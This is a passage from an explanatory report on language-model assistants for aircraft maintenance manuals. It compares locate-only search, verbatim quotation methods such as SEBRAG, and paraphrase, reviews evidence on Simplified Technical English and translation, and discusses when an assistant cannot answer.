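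Plants generally reserve continuous use for tasks that are complex or rare, or where a mistake could have serious and immediate consequences. A simple routine job may need only information use. People who know the procedure choose the level before the work begins, so a worker in a hurry doesn't have to judge the risk.

An assistant could work the same way. If the airline had already labeled each task, ordinary software could use the label to limit the kinds of reply available. A language model could easily misclassify the danger from the wording, because a technician might ask "How tight do these go?" about either a cabin fitting or a flight-control bolt.

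Labeling would take a lot of work, since the indexes Jo used for the Boeing 737 contain 8,229 tasks. An airline could start by treating every task as continuous use, then relax the level for groups of tasks as its engineers review them.

The comparison is limited because the nuclear levels govern how people use an approved procedure. Even at the lowest level, the text they look up is approved, so the levels don't establish that a machine's paraphrase is good enough. A label also doesn't ensure that people follow the steps. In the engine change that the ADAMS researchers watched, the technicians had the manual and noticed the warning about the circuit breakers, but still spilled fuel.

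### A system that only locates

Jo's system avoids the legal question by leaving the approved text where it is. To index a task, the software joins the titles on the task's path through the manual, as in "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal", and turns only that line, not the text of the procedure, into a vector. Titles change much less often than procedures do, so the index needs less work after each revision.

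The language model that re-ranks the search results doesn't receive the text of any procedure. It returns only position numbers, such as [3, 15, 7, 1], so it can't misquote the text. The titles and task numbers that technicians see come from the index.

In the test on 49,643 generated questions, re-ranking worked well despite typos. For questions about the maintenance manual, typos cut the top-five rate of an ordinary keyword search from 88% to 63%, while the re-ranker that did best on clean questions still reached about 89% on the questions with typos.

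Small models did nearly as well by this measure. One with 4 billion parameters put the right task in the top five 91% of the time, compared with 92% for a model with 70 billion. Jo concludes that small models are good enough to deploy. But the small model ranked the right task first only 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the larger one. That difference would matter to a technician who looks only at the first result.

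The test probably overstates the system's performance. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the same titles that the system searches, so the questions tend to share words or meaning with the index. A technician may instead describe something that appears only in the body of a procedure, such as a part number or the text of a caution, and an index of titles contains little that would match.

Titles can also be too similar. Jo found repeated failures with cleaning tasks that had nearly identical titles but different tools, steps or stages of maintenance. The system has no information about the aircraft's configuration or how far the technician has got in the job, either of which might distinguish the tasks.

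### What the trial with technicians measured

In Jo's trial with ten technicians, the right task appeared in the top ten results for 179 of 197 searches. The average time was 18 seconds, including opening the page and confirming that it was the right one. Of the successful searches, 58% took 10 seconds or less and 97% took a minute or less.

The technicians searched in both English and Korean, although the manuals were only in English. They succeeded in 95.9% of English searches and 86.0% of Korean ones, and 14 of the 18 failures were in Korean. Several technicians said the Korean phrasing felt less natural, and English aviation terms often have no standard Korean equivalent.

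Some searches failed because technicians wrote the way they talk at work. One typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" for a task officially titled "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal" ("L2" is the second door on the left). Another search, for "apu fuel drain mast", left out words that distinguished the task from several similar ones.

All 197 searches were for the same ten tasks. Jo gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.0% to 94.1% for the success rate, but repeated searches for one task aren't independent evidence about the thousands of others, so the uncertainty about how the system would perform across a whole manual is larger. Participants also knew which title to look for, unlike a technician who starts with a leaking pipe.

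The time savings are uncertain too. Jo couldn't collect timings from the airline's own viewer, so the technicians estimated how long their usual searches took. Their average estimate was 6.35 minutes, which gives the reported 95% reduction. The comparison figure for junior technicians, 15.41 minutes, came from what participants remembered of their early careers. Participants also used a mock viewer in a controlled setting, without an aircraft waiting. The system is probably much faster than browsing menus, but the saving could be quite different in a hangar.

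### The case for locating only

The best argument for a locate-only assistant is that it could save technicians much of the time they lose, without creating a second version of the instructions. Technicians complain more about finding the right procedure than about reading it. By Jo's figures, someone who looks up ten tasks in a shift would save about an hour. A paraphrase might also save some reading time, but it could contain a wrong value or leave out a warning.

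Opening the approved page lets the technician see the warnings, cross-references and applicability information in context. If the airline's viewer is up to date, the technician gets the current revision even when the assistant's index is slightly old. The airline also doesn't have to persuade a regulator that a paraphrase counts as maintenance data, because the technician works from the certified manual.

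When the assistant only locates the task, verification also becomes part of the job, because the technician must open the task to get any instructions and can't accept a torque value without looking it up. This fits EASA's principle better than an answer with an optional link, but the verification is still incomplete because a technician who sees that a task looks right can't tell whether the search missed a better one.

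A locate-only assistant can still mislead people, much as forced mapping does. Jo's printed prompt requires the model to select the five most relevant tasks from the list and doesn't let it answer that none fits. If the manual has no procedure for the problem, the technician still gets a ranked list, and the top result may look plausible. The system needs a "no matching task" result, which would require its own testing.

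The preview in Jo's design is another weak point. It lets technicians read a task before they open it in the certified viewer, but a vision-language model copies the text from the manual's pages. Tests on 20 Airbus A320 manuals and 20 Boeing 737 manuals found an average character error rate of 1.85%, or about 18 errors in a 1,000-character passage. Many could be harmless spacing mistakes, but a single wrong digit could change a torque value. Jo describes the text as verbatim, yet a technician working from the preview would be relying on a machine's copy. Showing an image of the original page would avoid these copying errors.

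### Will technicians read what they find?

A locate-only assistant protects the technician only if the technician reads the procedure. In Jo's trial, timing stopped once participants had confirmed the right page. They didn't have to read the steps or do the work, so the trial can't show whether faster searching leads to better maintenance.

The earlier surveys give grounds for doubt, because many technicians skip the manual on familiar jobs and a faster search removes only one of their reasons. A technician who wants a single torque value may also be annoyed when a locate-only assistant returns a 12-page procedure, and might instead ask a colleague, check a black book or try a general chatbot on a phone. All three could be worse than a well-tested assistant that quotes the manual. Nobody seems to have measured how often technicians would do this.

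Reading the manual may not be enough either, because some procedures, like the circuit-breaker list in the ADAMS case, are confusing as written. Trainees read most at the start of a job, so an assistant should open the procedure for them then.

When a technician is in the middle of a job, the assistant could open the approved page at the relevant step and keep that step's warnings and conditions on the screen. This would address the complaint about the 12-page procedure without generating any text. The software would need a record of which warnings apply to which steps, and an index built only from titles doesn't contain that information.

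## When is a verbatim quotation safe?

Some technicians will want the torque value itself, not a link to the page. An assistant can quote it exactly if ordinary software copies the text from the manual, but the quotation may still omit information the technician needs to do the work. Most tests so far have measured exactness, and some reward quotations that are too short.

### Copying by position

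A language model generates the text it puts in quotation marks, so it can change the source's wording. Ha and colleagues asked their Cessna 172 assistant which note applies to two-piece fuel injection nozzles. It replied with what looked like a quotation, "Individual two-piece nozzles should be kept as matched assemblies." The reference answer also includes a prohibition on mixing components from different nozzles, which the assistant left out. A technician who trusted the quotation marks would have no reason to look for the missing prohibition.

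SEBRAG avoids this problem because the model never writes the answer. Signé and colleagues at Airbus Protect and the University of Toulouse gave the model one tool, a function called *substring*, which takes a document's identifier and the positions of the first and last words to copy. The prompt describes the tool, gives examples and requires the model to reply only with a call to it.

The worked example uses the manual for the WT9 Dynamic, a two-seat light aircraft. The model receives a passage from the manual and a list that numbers each word from 1 to 161. For the question "What is this aircraft used for?", the correct output is document *doc1*, first word 149, last word 153. Software then copies those five words, "sporting, recreation and tourist flying", from the passage.

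The example also shows how an exact quotation can mislead. The five-word answer omits the words that follow it in the manual's sentence, "and is approved for VFR day operation only". These words limit operation to daytime flight under visual flight rules (VFR), under which pilots navigate by what they can see.

A variant, E-SEBRAG, calls the model twice. In the first call, the model writes an answer that should match part of the supplied text, here "sporting, recreation and tourist flying". In the second, it receives that answer and the passages, and gives the answer's start and end positions, 149 and 153. The idea is that finding a known string should be easier than choosing an answer and counting words at once.

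### The test on a light-aircraft manual

Models also had trouble finding a known string. Signé and colleagues gave two models passages and the exact string to extract from them. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 70B, a version of the same Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When the words were numbered, Llama extracted the string exactly 59% of the time and DeepSeek 76%. Without the numbers, the rates were 3% and 6%.

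An ordinary text search would always find such a string if it is in the manual, so an operator using the two-step variant could replace the second call with one. No match would mean that the model had reworded the manual, and the assistant could then withhold the answer.

The researchers then tested question answering with 100 questions, which Gemini 1.5 Pro generated from the Dynamic manual and people checked. Each question has a reference answer copied from the manual, and these answers range from single pressure settings to the procedure for bleeding the brakes. The search returned five passages for each question.

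In the table below, consistency is a score from HHEM, a model trained to estimate whether one text agrees with another. Similarity to the reference answer is BERTScore, the measure that Ha and colleagues used. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model and method | Consistency with the source | Similarity to the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, answer in its own words | 0.836 | 0.746 |
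| Llama 70B, SEBRAG | 0.939 | 0.701 |
| Llama 70B, two-step variant | 0.926 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek 70B, answer in its own words | 0.794 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek 70B, SEBRAG | 0.931 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek 70B, two-step variant | 0.914 | 0.650 |

Copying made answers more consistent with the manual but, especially for Llama, less like the right answer. Failed searches don't explain the drop, because the gap widened when the right passage was guaranteed to be among the five retrieved, with Llama's own wording scoring 0.828 and SEBRAG 0.741. Llama probably often picked the wrong positions, as it did when it was given the string.

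### Errors by the judging model

Signé and colleagues also used another language model to judge the faithfulness score, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports. With each of the three methods, both models correctly answered a question about how to move the aircraft on the ground, naming pushing or pulling, a tow bar and taxiing. The judge wrongly marked three of these six answers as hallucinated, while HHEM scored all six between 0.93 and 0.98.

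The results for two smaller models suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. Both are based on BERT and can only mark the start and end of an answer in the manual, so everything they return is copied from it. The judge gave them faithfulness scores of 0.910 and 0.947, which means that it rejected roughly 5% to 9% of the claims in copied text. Some rejections may be fair, because a fragment can change its meaning without the rest of its sentence.

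The errors could also lead an operator to choose the wrong system. When the right passage was always available, the judge scored answers in the models' own words at 0.921 and SEBRAG's copied answers at just under 0.90. An operator can check whether a quotation is exact without a judge, by searching for it in the manual.

### Exact quotations inside a written answer

The group presented SEBRAG at ICTIR, an information retrieval conference, in 2025. It has since built a system that mixes the model's own sentences with guaranteed quotations. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call the method constrained hybrid decoding. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, after which it can only copy source text until the closing bracket.

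The restriction works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Before each token, the model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score ℓ(*v*), and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Let *S* be the tokens quoted so far and *C* the set of retrieved passages. The permitted next tokens are

*F*(*S*, *C*) = {*v* : *S* followed by *v* appears as continuous text in some passage in *C*}.

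The software keeps ℓ(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or is the closing bracket, and otherwise replaces it with −∞, which gives that token a probability of zero. If the retrieved text contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has just quoted "August", it can continue with "2," but cannot skip to "1955".

The researchers tried the method on 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space, using three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received the right passage and four irrelevant ones. With the restriction, 98.6% to 100% of quotations were exact. When the models wrote their own quotations in brackets without it, 75% to 94% were exact. In one inexact quotation, the source said a job was open to "anyone", but the model quoted it as "anyone in the general public". The few failures with the restriction seem to have occurred when a model produced the bracket joined to a letter, which didn't trigger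 the copying mode.

With the restriction on, the quoted text matched the reference answer exactly for only 16% to 38% of questions, although it contained a correct answer for 75% to 87%. Replies took a little over four seconds with the restriction and under one second without it. The longer wait is probably acceptable in a hangar. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, so the results don't show how well the method would work on maintenance manuals.

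### How an exact quotation misleads

One question in the Dynamic test is how to clean the fuel strainer. The reference answer is "with compressed air". It omits any instructions in the manual for shutting off the fuel, removing the strainer or checking for leaks afterwards. The quotation may be enough for a technician who has already removed the strainer, but a trainee starting the job also needs those instructions.

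Scoring against such short references rewards truncation. Suppose the reference is "with compressed air" and the full instruction containing it has 24 words. An assistant that quotes the full instruction has a word precision of 12.5% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 22%. An assistant that quotes only the three reference words scores 100%. An operator who tuned an assistant to raise this score would teach it to leave out the surrounding text.

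An exact quotation can omit a warning that appears in another passage. The caution for the GIA 63 avionics unit, for example, comes three pages after the start of the procedure, so quoting only the first page would leave it out. An exact quotation can also give the torque for the wrong aircraft variant. The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the retrieved text, so if the search returned pages for both variants, either value would pass.

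Restricting the model to copied text can make an error harder to notice. For example, a model about to quote a torque might give 60% probability to "110", 30% to "75" and 10% to "90". The retrieved pages contain only 75 and 90, so the software rules out 110. Ignoring the closing bracket, the probability of "75" then rises to 75% and that of "90" to 25%. If the right answer is to follow the nameplate on the wheel, both numbers are wrong. The restriction has replaced a fabricated number with one that the technician will find on the page, which is something like a forced mapping.

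SEBRAG has a similar problem because it has to copy something even when the retrieved passages don't contain an answer. Signé and colleagues acknowledge this and say the system needs a way to report that no answer is present. Their later system lets the model write "No answer".

The guarantee also covers only the software's copy of the manual, which may differ from the original. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from research papers using only copied text. The software that converted the papers replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. If this happened to a maintenance manual, an assistant could quote a sentence perfectly but leave out the formula it depends on.

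### How much should the assistant quote?

Hospital staff under time pressure also need exact wording from long guidelines. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of guidelines from a London hospital, had a model choose the lines needed to answer each question, and used software to copy them. In a second method, the model itself copied the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely and labeled each as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.

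Three clinicians, all members of the research team, compared the answers to 96 questions with the original guidelines.

| Clinicians' rating | Numbered lines | Smallest safe set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The method whose prompt explicitly requested safety-critical text left out something major in 16 of the 96 answers. One answer about pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) gave the core treatment but omitted a medicine to prescribe alongside it and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The prompt for numbered lines also requested as little text as possible, so the request for brevity can't fully explain the difference between the methods. But the numbered-line answers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the other method,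 and the extra text probably included details that the other method dropped.

There could still be some risk of major omissions, even though none appeared in 96 answers. If the true rate were 3.1%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, since (1 − 0.031)^96 ≈ 0.05. The guidelines were also short, averaging about 750 words. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, the lines one model selected totaled 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. A technician might miss the one important line in a reply that long.

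People also find it hard to decide where a quotation should begin and end. Recski and colleagues marked the useful text in 100 passages from research papers and found the choice subjective. For one query, they kept 92 characters of one 4,700-character passage and about three-quarters of another. The best model had an F1 score of only 53.6% against their choices.

Maintenance manuals are easier to quote safely because they are already divided into steps. An operator can make the step the smallest unit an assistant may quote, so the model never has to decide where to end a quotation partway through a step. The assistant also needs to include with each step anything elsewhere that would change how the technician carries it out: its warnings and cautions, any condition on it, the aircraft it applies to and the revision it comes from.

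Quoting a step with its warnings can still leave out something important. Suppose a technician removing the Cessna's VHF antenna asks only how to disconnect the cable. The third and last step answers the question, but the instruction to switch off the power is in the first. The quotation therefore also has to include the setup the step relies on. For a three-step job, the simplest solution is to quote the whole procedure.

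A complete quotation takes longer to read. At the reading speeds given in the helicopter eye-tracking study, the 109-word hospital answers would take 16 to 33 seconds, longer than the average look at the manual by technicians in that study. The assistant could put warnings and conditions first and the requested step directly below them, with a link to the full procedure. A bare number at the top would be quicker to read, but the technician might stop before reading the warnings and conditions.

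### Structured manuals

Software can assemble such a quotation reliably if the manual labels its parts. S1000D, an international specification for technical publications that manufacturers use for aircraft, ships and land vehicles, provides these labels. Writers divide the manual into data modules, each covering one subject, such as removing a particular wheel. They store each module in XML, a format in which tags mark what each piece of text is for. The software can then identify a warning by its tag, wherever the warning appears on the page.

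| What the quotation needs | Where a procedural data module keeps it |
|---|---|
| Which task this is | A data module code and a title |
| Revision | An issue number and date, next to the code |
| Applicability | A statement for the whole module and, where needed, for individual steps |
| Setup, such as switching off the power | A section of preliminary requirements before the steps |
| Special tools and materials | The same section |
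| Warnings and cautions | The preliminary requirements, or the step they concern |
| Work needed afterwards | A section of closing requirements |

*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* points out that technicians using the Lycoming engine manual often learn that they need a special tool only when they reach the step that uses it. Quoting an earlier step from that manual would not warn them that they will need the tool.

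With data modules, an assistant could adapt SEBRAG's approach by having the model output a data module code and a step identifier instead of counting words. Software would check that the step exists, copy all of it, and collect the warnings, setup, applicability and issue date from their labeled places. Because the model wouldn't choose the first or last word of the quotation, it couldn't cut a sentence short.

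Software could filter out steps that don't apply to the aircraft before the model sees them. Suppose a module has two versions of the step for tightening an axle nut, one specifying 75 inch-pounds for serial numbers 1 to 120 and the other 90 inch-pounds for later aircraft. If the technician is working on aircraft 135, the software removes the first version, so the assistant can't quote 75. If the assistant doesn't know the serial number, it should ask for it before quoting a value.

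Labels can't fix poor writing, so if the writer put a warning in a different module without linking to it, the software won't find it.

Many manuals also have no such labels. The Dynamic and Cessna manuals in these tests were PDF files, so an operator would have to work out where each step, warning and condition begins and ends, then have someone check the result, which is a lot of work for a large manual. Ive and colleagues had to clean up their text by hand after extracting it from PDFs, and their London guidelines came to fewer than 19,000 words. Until an operator has done this work, it would be safer to show images of the original pages for the whole procedure, with the relevant step highlighted, than to quote the step alone.

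## When does a paraphrase help, and what can it lose?

An exact quotation doesn't help a technician who misunderstands it. Aircraft manuals are usually written in English, but about 80% of maintenance technicians worldwide are not native English speakers, according to *The case of English for aviation maintenance* (Wang and Friginal, 2025).

Flight Safety Foundation's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007) repeats an anecdote from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body. A service bulletin "proscribed" (prohibited) a procedure, but the technician took the word to mean "prescribed" and did the forbidden work. "Do not do this procedure" would have been much harder to misread.

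Experiments suggest that rewording helps most when instructions are difficult and, less consistently, when readers' English is weaker. But the reworded text in those experiments was prepared in advance, whereas a language model paraphrases as it answers and can lose a condition or a prohibition.

### Simplified Technical English

Simplified Technical English is a restricted form of English for maintenance documents. European airlines asked for it in the late 1970s, and international standards for aircraft maintenance documents have required it since 1987. Its dictionary has about 1,000 general words, and writers add the technical names and verbs they need. Each approved word has one meaning, and the dictionary leaves out synonyms, so writers use "start" instead of "begin" or "initiate". "Turn" means to move something around its axis, so "Turn off the power" becomes "Stop the power supply".

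The rules also favor active verbs, short sentences and specific warnings. One of the specification's examples replaces "Extreme cleanliness of oxygen tubes is imperative" with a longer version that gives the technician an action (make sure that the tubes are fully clean) and a reason (this helps to prevent contamination and explosions).

Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, tested how well 175 working technicians understood 16 work cards (the sheets that set out a job). The cards varied in difficulty, language and layout. Technicians understood the cards in Simplified English significantly better than the others, and the gain was largest for difficult cards and for non-native speakers. Layout made no difference.

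Other studies found less benefit from Simplified English. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five experiments from the 1990s, including the one described above. Only two showed a significant overall advantage, and in both the advantage came from the difficult cards. None showed that Simplified English saved time, and in one experiment, people reading the easier cards took longer with the simplified version.

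Two of the experiments without a significant result tested only non-native speakers, the group that should have gained most. Eckert (1997), in *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican aviation schools with task cards from Boeing. Scores were higher with Simplified English, but the difference could have been due to chance. Stewart, in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested 41 students from 21 countries at a technical school in Canada and also found a small, non-significant advantage. Weaker readers seemed to benefit more. With about 20 people in each group, Stewart's test needed a very large difference, around 0.9 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Eckert's result is harder to explain by sample size because the study had more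 participants.

Comprehension tests don't show whether people do the job correctly. Chervak and Drury (2003) therefore had experienced and inexperienced participants work on a small engine, using the original instructions, a version in Simplified English or a hybrid of the two. People made fewer errors with Simplified English and more with the hybrid, regardless of their experience or the difficulty of the task. The evidence from hands-on work is less settled than this result suggests, because Jahchan and colleagues list Chervak's 1996 thesis, which also tested performance of a maintenance procedure, among the studies with no significant advantage.

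The FAA's reviewers recommend improving the documents themselves. Key and colleagues advise writers to test documents with users and to use the Documentation Design Aid, a tool for making airline work cards easier to read and understand. Both steps happen before a card reaches the hangar, so everyone gets the same improved text.

### Translation for second-language readers

A study for the FAA compared several kinds of help for technicians reading in a second language. It covered 941 maintenance personnel in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Outside the United States, Simplified English had no consistent effect on non-native speakers. Neither a glossary nor a bilingual coach produced a significant improvement. Only translation into the technician's own language helped consistently, and translating everything except the technical terms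 worked as well as translating the whole text.

Where a figure is available, the gain from translation was modest. *Language error in aviation maintenance* (Ma, 2005) reports a speed gain of about 10% from a Chinese translation among 254 aviation maintenance personnel at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. The benefit appeared as speed because participants tended to keep their accuracy constant and take as long as they needed.

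Partial translation lets a technician match an English term in a Korean sentence, such as "fuel drain mast", to the manual, the parts catalog and the label on the aircraft. As Jo's technicians pointed out, many such terms have no standard Korean equivalent, so an assistant that translated them would have to choose its own.

### Which changes make an instruction clearer?

"Use simpler language" is too vague an instruction for a model. In *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) tested ten specific rewriting rules in French on 55 nuclear engineers and 34 people from outside the industry. They rewrote 20 instructions from nuclear procedures and wrote matching sentences about cooking. Participants memorized a three-digit number, read a sentence for a limited time, then judged whether a statement about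 it was true. Holding the number in memory made it harder to work out an unclear sentence from what they already knew.

The table shows five of the rules. Partial eta squared is the variation in scores that an effect explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of 0.14 or more is large by a common rule of thumb.

| Rule | Result | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
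| Use positive wording instead of negations | Helped everyone | 0.231 |
| Write quantities as numerals | Helped everyone | 0.279 |
| Write limits as "X or more" or "X or less" | Helped everyone | 0.266 |
| Mark conditions with "if" and "otherwise" | Helped with cooking sentences, but not experts reading nuclear ones | 0.106, for the difference between subjects |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | No benefit | Not significant |

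These results are promising but narrow. There were twenty nuclear instructions for ten rules, or two per rule, so one unusual sentence could have a large influence. Only 48 people completed the half of the experiment that covered numerals and limits.

Even so, the sentence-length result is a reason not to assume that shorter text is clearer. Jahchan and colleagues describe an older NASA experiment on spoken cockpit alerts with a similar result. Pilots reacted about a second faster to "The fuel pressure is low" than to "fuel low", even counting the extra time the full sentence took to play. An assistant that cuts a step down to its key words may make the step slower to understand.

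Positive wording also has limits in maintenance. "Fit a new nut" is a reasonable substitute for "Do not reuse the nut". But "Do not start the engine" has no exact positive equivalent, so a model that rewords it positively could lose the prohibition.

Martel and colleagues had three technical writers or nuclear specialists check that each rewritten nuclear sentence kept its meaning, and used only sentences that passed. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of accurate rewording. An assistant that paraphrases on request offers that benefit only when its paraphrase is accurate.

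A paraphrase may also help less if the manual already follows Simplified Technical English. The 1990s experiments compared ordinary English with simplified English. A language model that turns an already simplified procedure into flowing prose may undo the simplification by bringing back synonyms and joining short sentences. Operators should test paraphrases against their own manual.

### How rewording changes an instruction

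Small changes can make an instruction wrong while leaving it easy to read. The examples below are invented.

| Change | Approved text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "If the seal is worn, replace it." | "Replace the seal." |
| Broadened claim | "Use this grease on the front bearing." | "Use this grease on the bearings." |
| Changed unit | "Torque to 75 inch-pounds." | "Torque to 75 foot-pounds." |
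| Weakened prohibition | "Do not reuse the nut." | "It's best to use a new nut." |
| Reordered steps | "Disconnect the battery. Remove the cover." | "Remove the cover and disconnect the battery." |

The wrong unit would make the torque twelve times too high. An unnecessary new seal might only waste money.

People also change the meaning of text when they paraphrase it. Jahchan and colleagues criticize a plain-English rewrite in which a sentence about "high-quality learning environments" became "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." A learning environment need not be a school, and the rewrite drops the original's point that learning is ongoing. One of Simplified Technical English's own examples is also debatable. It changes "The test can be continued by the operator" to "Continue the test," which turns an option into an order if "can" gave permission.

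An airline's rewritten maintenance instructions have contributed to an accident. *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes an Airbus A320 that left the runway after somebody had cross-wired a connector in its anti-skid system. The airline's job card had reversed the order of some steps, and its final test of the system was inadequate. The manufacturer's diagram was also unconventional, and the connectors were easy to swap, so the card was only one of several causes.

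Language models have made similar changes in tests on technical text. For example, the Cessna assistant left out the rule against mixing nozzle parts. Neither that study nor the tests on the light-aircraft manual measured how often a model dropped a condition or weakened a prohibition, so an operator can't tell from their average scores how many answers would be dangerous.

### A fluent paraphrase with two errors

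Suppose the approved procedure for refitting a gearbox cover reads as follows. The procedure is invented.

> CAUTION: Do not tighten the bolts while the gearbox is hot. This can crack the cover.
>
> 1. Let the gearbox cool for at least 30 minutes.
> 2. Put the new gasket and the cover on the gearbox.
> 3. Tighten the six bolts by hand.
> 4. Torque the bolts to 20 newton-meters. If the threads are oiled, torque the bolts to 15 newton-meters.
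> 5. Fill the gearbox with oil.

An assistant might give this paraphrase:

> Let the gearbox cool for up to 30 minutes. Do not tighten the bolts while it is hot, because this can crack the cover. Put the new gasket and the cover on the gearbox and tighten the six bolts by hand. Then torque the bolts to between 15 and 20 newton-meters. Finally, fill the gearbox with oil.

The paraphrase reads well and keeps the caution, but it gives the wrong waiting time and the wrong torque. It changes "at least 30 minutes" to "up to 30 minutes", so a technician could start after ten, when the outside feels cool but the metal inside is still hot. It also merges two torque values, each for a different condition, into a range. A technician with dry threads might choose 15 and leave the bolts loose, while one with oiled threads might choose 20 and overtighten them, because oil reduces friction and more of the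 turning force stretches the bolt.

A score based on matching words would miss both errors. Leaving out the caution label and step numbers, the procedure has 62 words and the paraphrase has 57, of which 49 match. The F1 score is therefore 2 × 49 / (57 + 62), or 82%. Compare a freer version that gets everything right:

> Don't tighten bolts on a hot gearbox, because the cover can crack. Wait half an hour or more for it to cool. Fit a new gasket and then the cover, and do up all six bolts by hand. Use 15 newton-meters of torque if there is oil on the threads and 20 if there isn't. Then refill the gearbox with oil.

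This one has 61 words, 34 of which match, so it scores only 55%. An operator who chose between the two by word overlap would pick the dangerous one.

BERTScore would be fairer to the correct version because it gives credit for synonyms. But it averages over all the words, so the two errors would barely lower the faulty paraphrase's score. Checking that every number appears in the source would also miss the errors, since 15, 20 and 30 all appear there.

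A better check would compare each number along with its details. For the waiting time, it would compare the value, the unit and whether it is a minimum or a maximum. For the torque, it would include the condition of the threads. The software should also compare the order of the steps and check that the paraphrase keeps every "do not". Writing the limit as "30 minutes or more", a form that helped readers in the nuclear experiment, would make the comparison easier.

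A mechanic may not notice when a paraphrase is wrong. In the FAA study, people usually discovered language errors early because the mechanic asked for help or looked puzzled. A smooth paraphrase gives the mechanic no reason to do either. It can also hide a fault in the manual. An FAA inspector told the 2012 documentation workshop that reviewers found errors in almost every set of instructions they examined. If two sentences in a procedure contradict each other, a puzzled mechanic may report it, but a model may give only one reading and leave out the contradiction.

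### Explaining, defining, previewing and restating

An assistant can define a difficult word without replacing the instructions. If one had told the technician that "proscribed" means "prohibited", the forbidden work might not have happened. But the technician saw no reason to ask, and the glossary in the FAA study produced no significant benefit. Marking unusual words in the text automatically might work better than waiting for questions. The definition should come from the manual's own glossary if it has one, because a common word can have a special meaning there.

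Explaining why a step exists may help a technician take it seriously. The oxygen-tube example in Simplified Technical English does this by naming the danger. But manuals often give no reason, and a model can invent a plausible one. In the gearbox example, an assistant might explain that the 30-minute wait prevents burns. A technician wearing heat-resistant gloves could then decide the wait is unnecessary and open the cover early. An assistant should give a reason only if the documents contain it. Otherwise it should say that they don't explain the step.

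A short overview before the work suits technicians who read most at the start of a job, as those in the helicopter study did. It could tell them that the job involves a cooling period, a new gasket and a torque that depends on the condition of the threads. It should leave out the torque values so that nobody can do the job from the overview alone. A line such as "Check the thread condition in step 4" gives the technician a reason to open the procedure.

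Restating the steps themselves carries the most risk, because the technician may work directly from the new text. It also produced the gains in the experiments, especially for long or difficult procedures. An airline that wants those gains can prepare the rewording in advance for the steps technicians ask about most. A language model could draft it, specialists could check it as they did in the nuclear experiment, and the assistant could then show the checked version unchanged. When the manual changes, the software should withdraw the rewording until somebody has checked it again.

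### Showing the paraphrase beside the original

If the assistant shows the paraphrase next to the approved text, the technician can read the easier version and check it against the original without following a link. But the original protects technicians only if they read it, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether they do. Technicians who are satisfied with the paraphrase may still ignore the original, just as most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues ignored the links.

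Reading both versions of the gearbox procedure would also take about twice as long as reading one. Many people in the middle of a job would probably read only the easier one.

The display could make the approved text harder to skip by showing each original step first, with a paraphrase under it when the technician asks for one. The paraphrase could also leave out every value and refer to the step instead, as in "The torque is lower if the threads are oiled. Use the value in step 4." The technician then has to look at the approved text to finish the job. But a paraphrase without values can still put steps in the wrong order.

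In the engine experiment, the hybrid instructions led to more errors than the original wording did, which is a reason to be careful about mixing original and paraphrased text. The result may not apply to a side-by-side display, which keeps the versions apart. It applies more directly to an assistant that quotes two steps, paraphrases the next two and presents all four as one list.

A technician reading in a second language may not understand the original well enough to check a translation against it. The translation should keep the technical terms in English, and software should copy the numbers and units directly from the manual instead of having the model generate them. A bilingual specialist still needs to check the conditions and prohibitions, because the technicians who depend most on the translation are the least able to notice a missing "do not".

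## How can an assistant tell that it should not answer?

Locating, quoting and paraphrasing all depend on the manual having an answer and the assistant finding it. Otherwise the assistant should abstain, but models do this unreliably. They may answer when they should abstain (a missed abstention) or decline when they could have answered correctly (a needless refusal). A change that reduces one error often increases the other.

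### Three reasons to abstain

The documents may not contain the answer, the question may leave out something the answer depends on, or the model may have low confidence even though the documents contain the answer. Each case calls for a different reply.

| Reason | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The documents don't contain the answer | Nobody has loaded the manual for this wheel | "The manuals loaded here don't cover this wheel." |
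| The question is underspecified | The torque is 75 inch-pounds for Model A and 90 for Model B, and the technician hasn't named the model | "Which model and serial number are you working on?" |
| The model is unsure | The torque is in a crowded table that the model may have misread | "I can't read this table reliably, so here is the page." |

Missing revision information is a special case. If the index holds two revisions of a page, the operator should remove the old one, because a technician may not know which is current.

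An assistant that gives the wrong reason for not answering can mislead the technician. A technician who is told that the manual doesn't cover a wheel may stop looking for a procedure that exists, when the assistant only needed to know the model.

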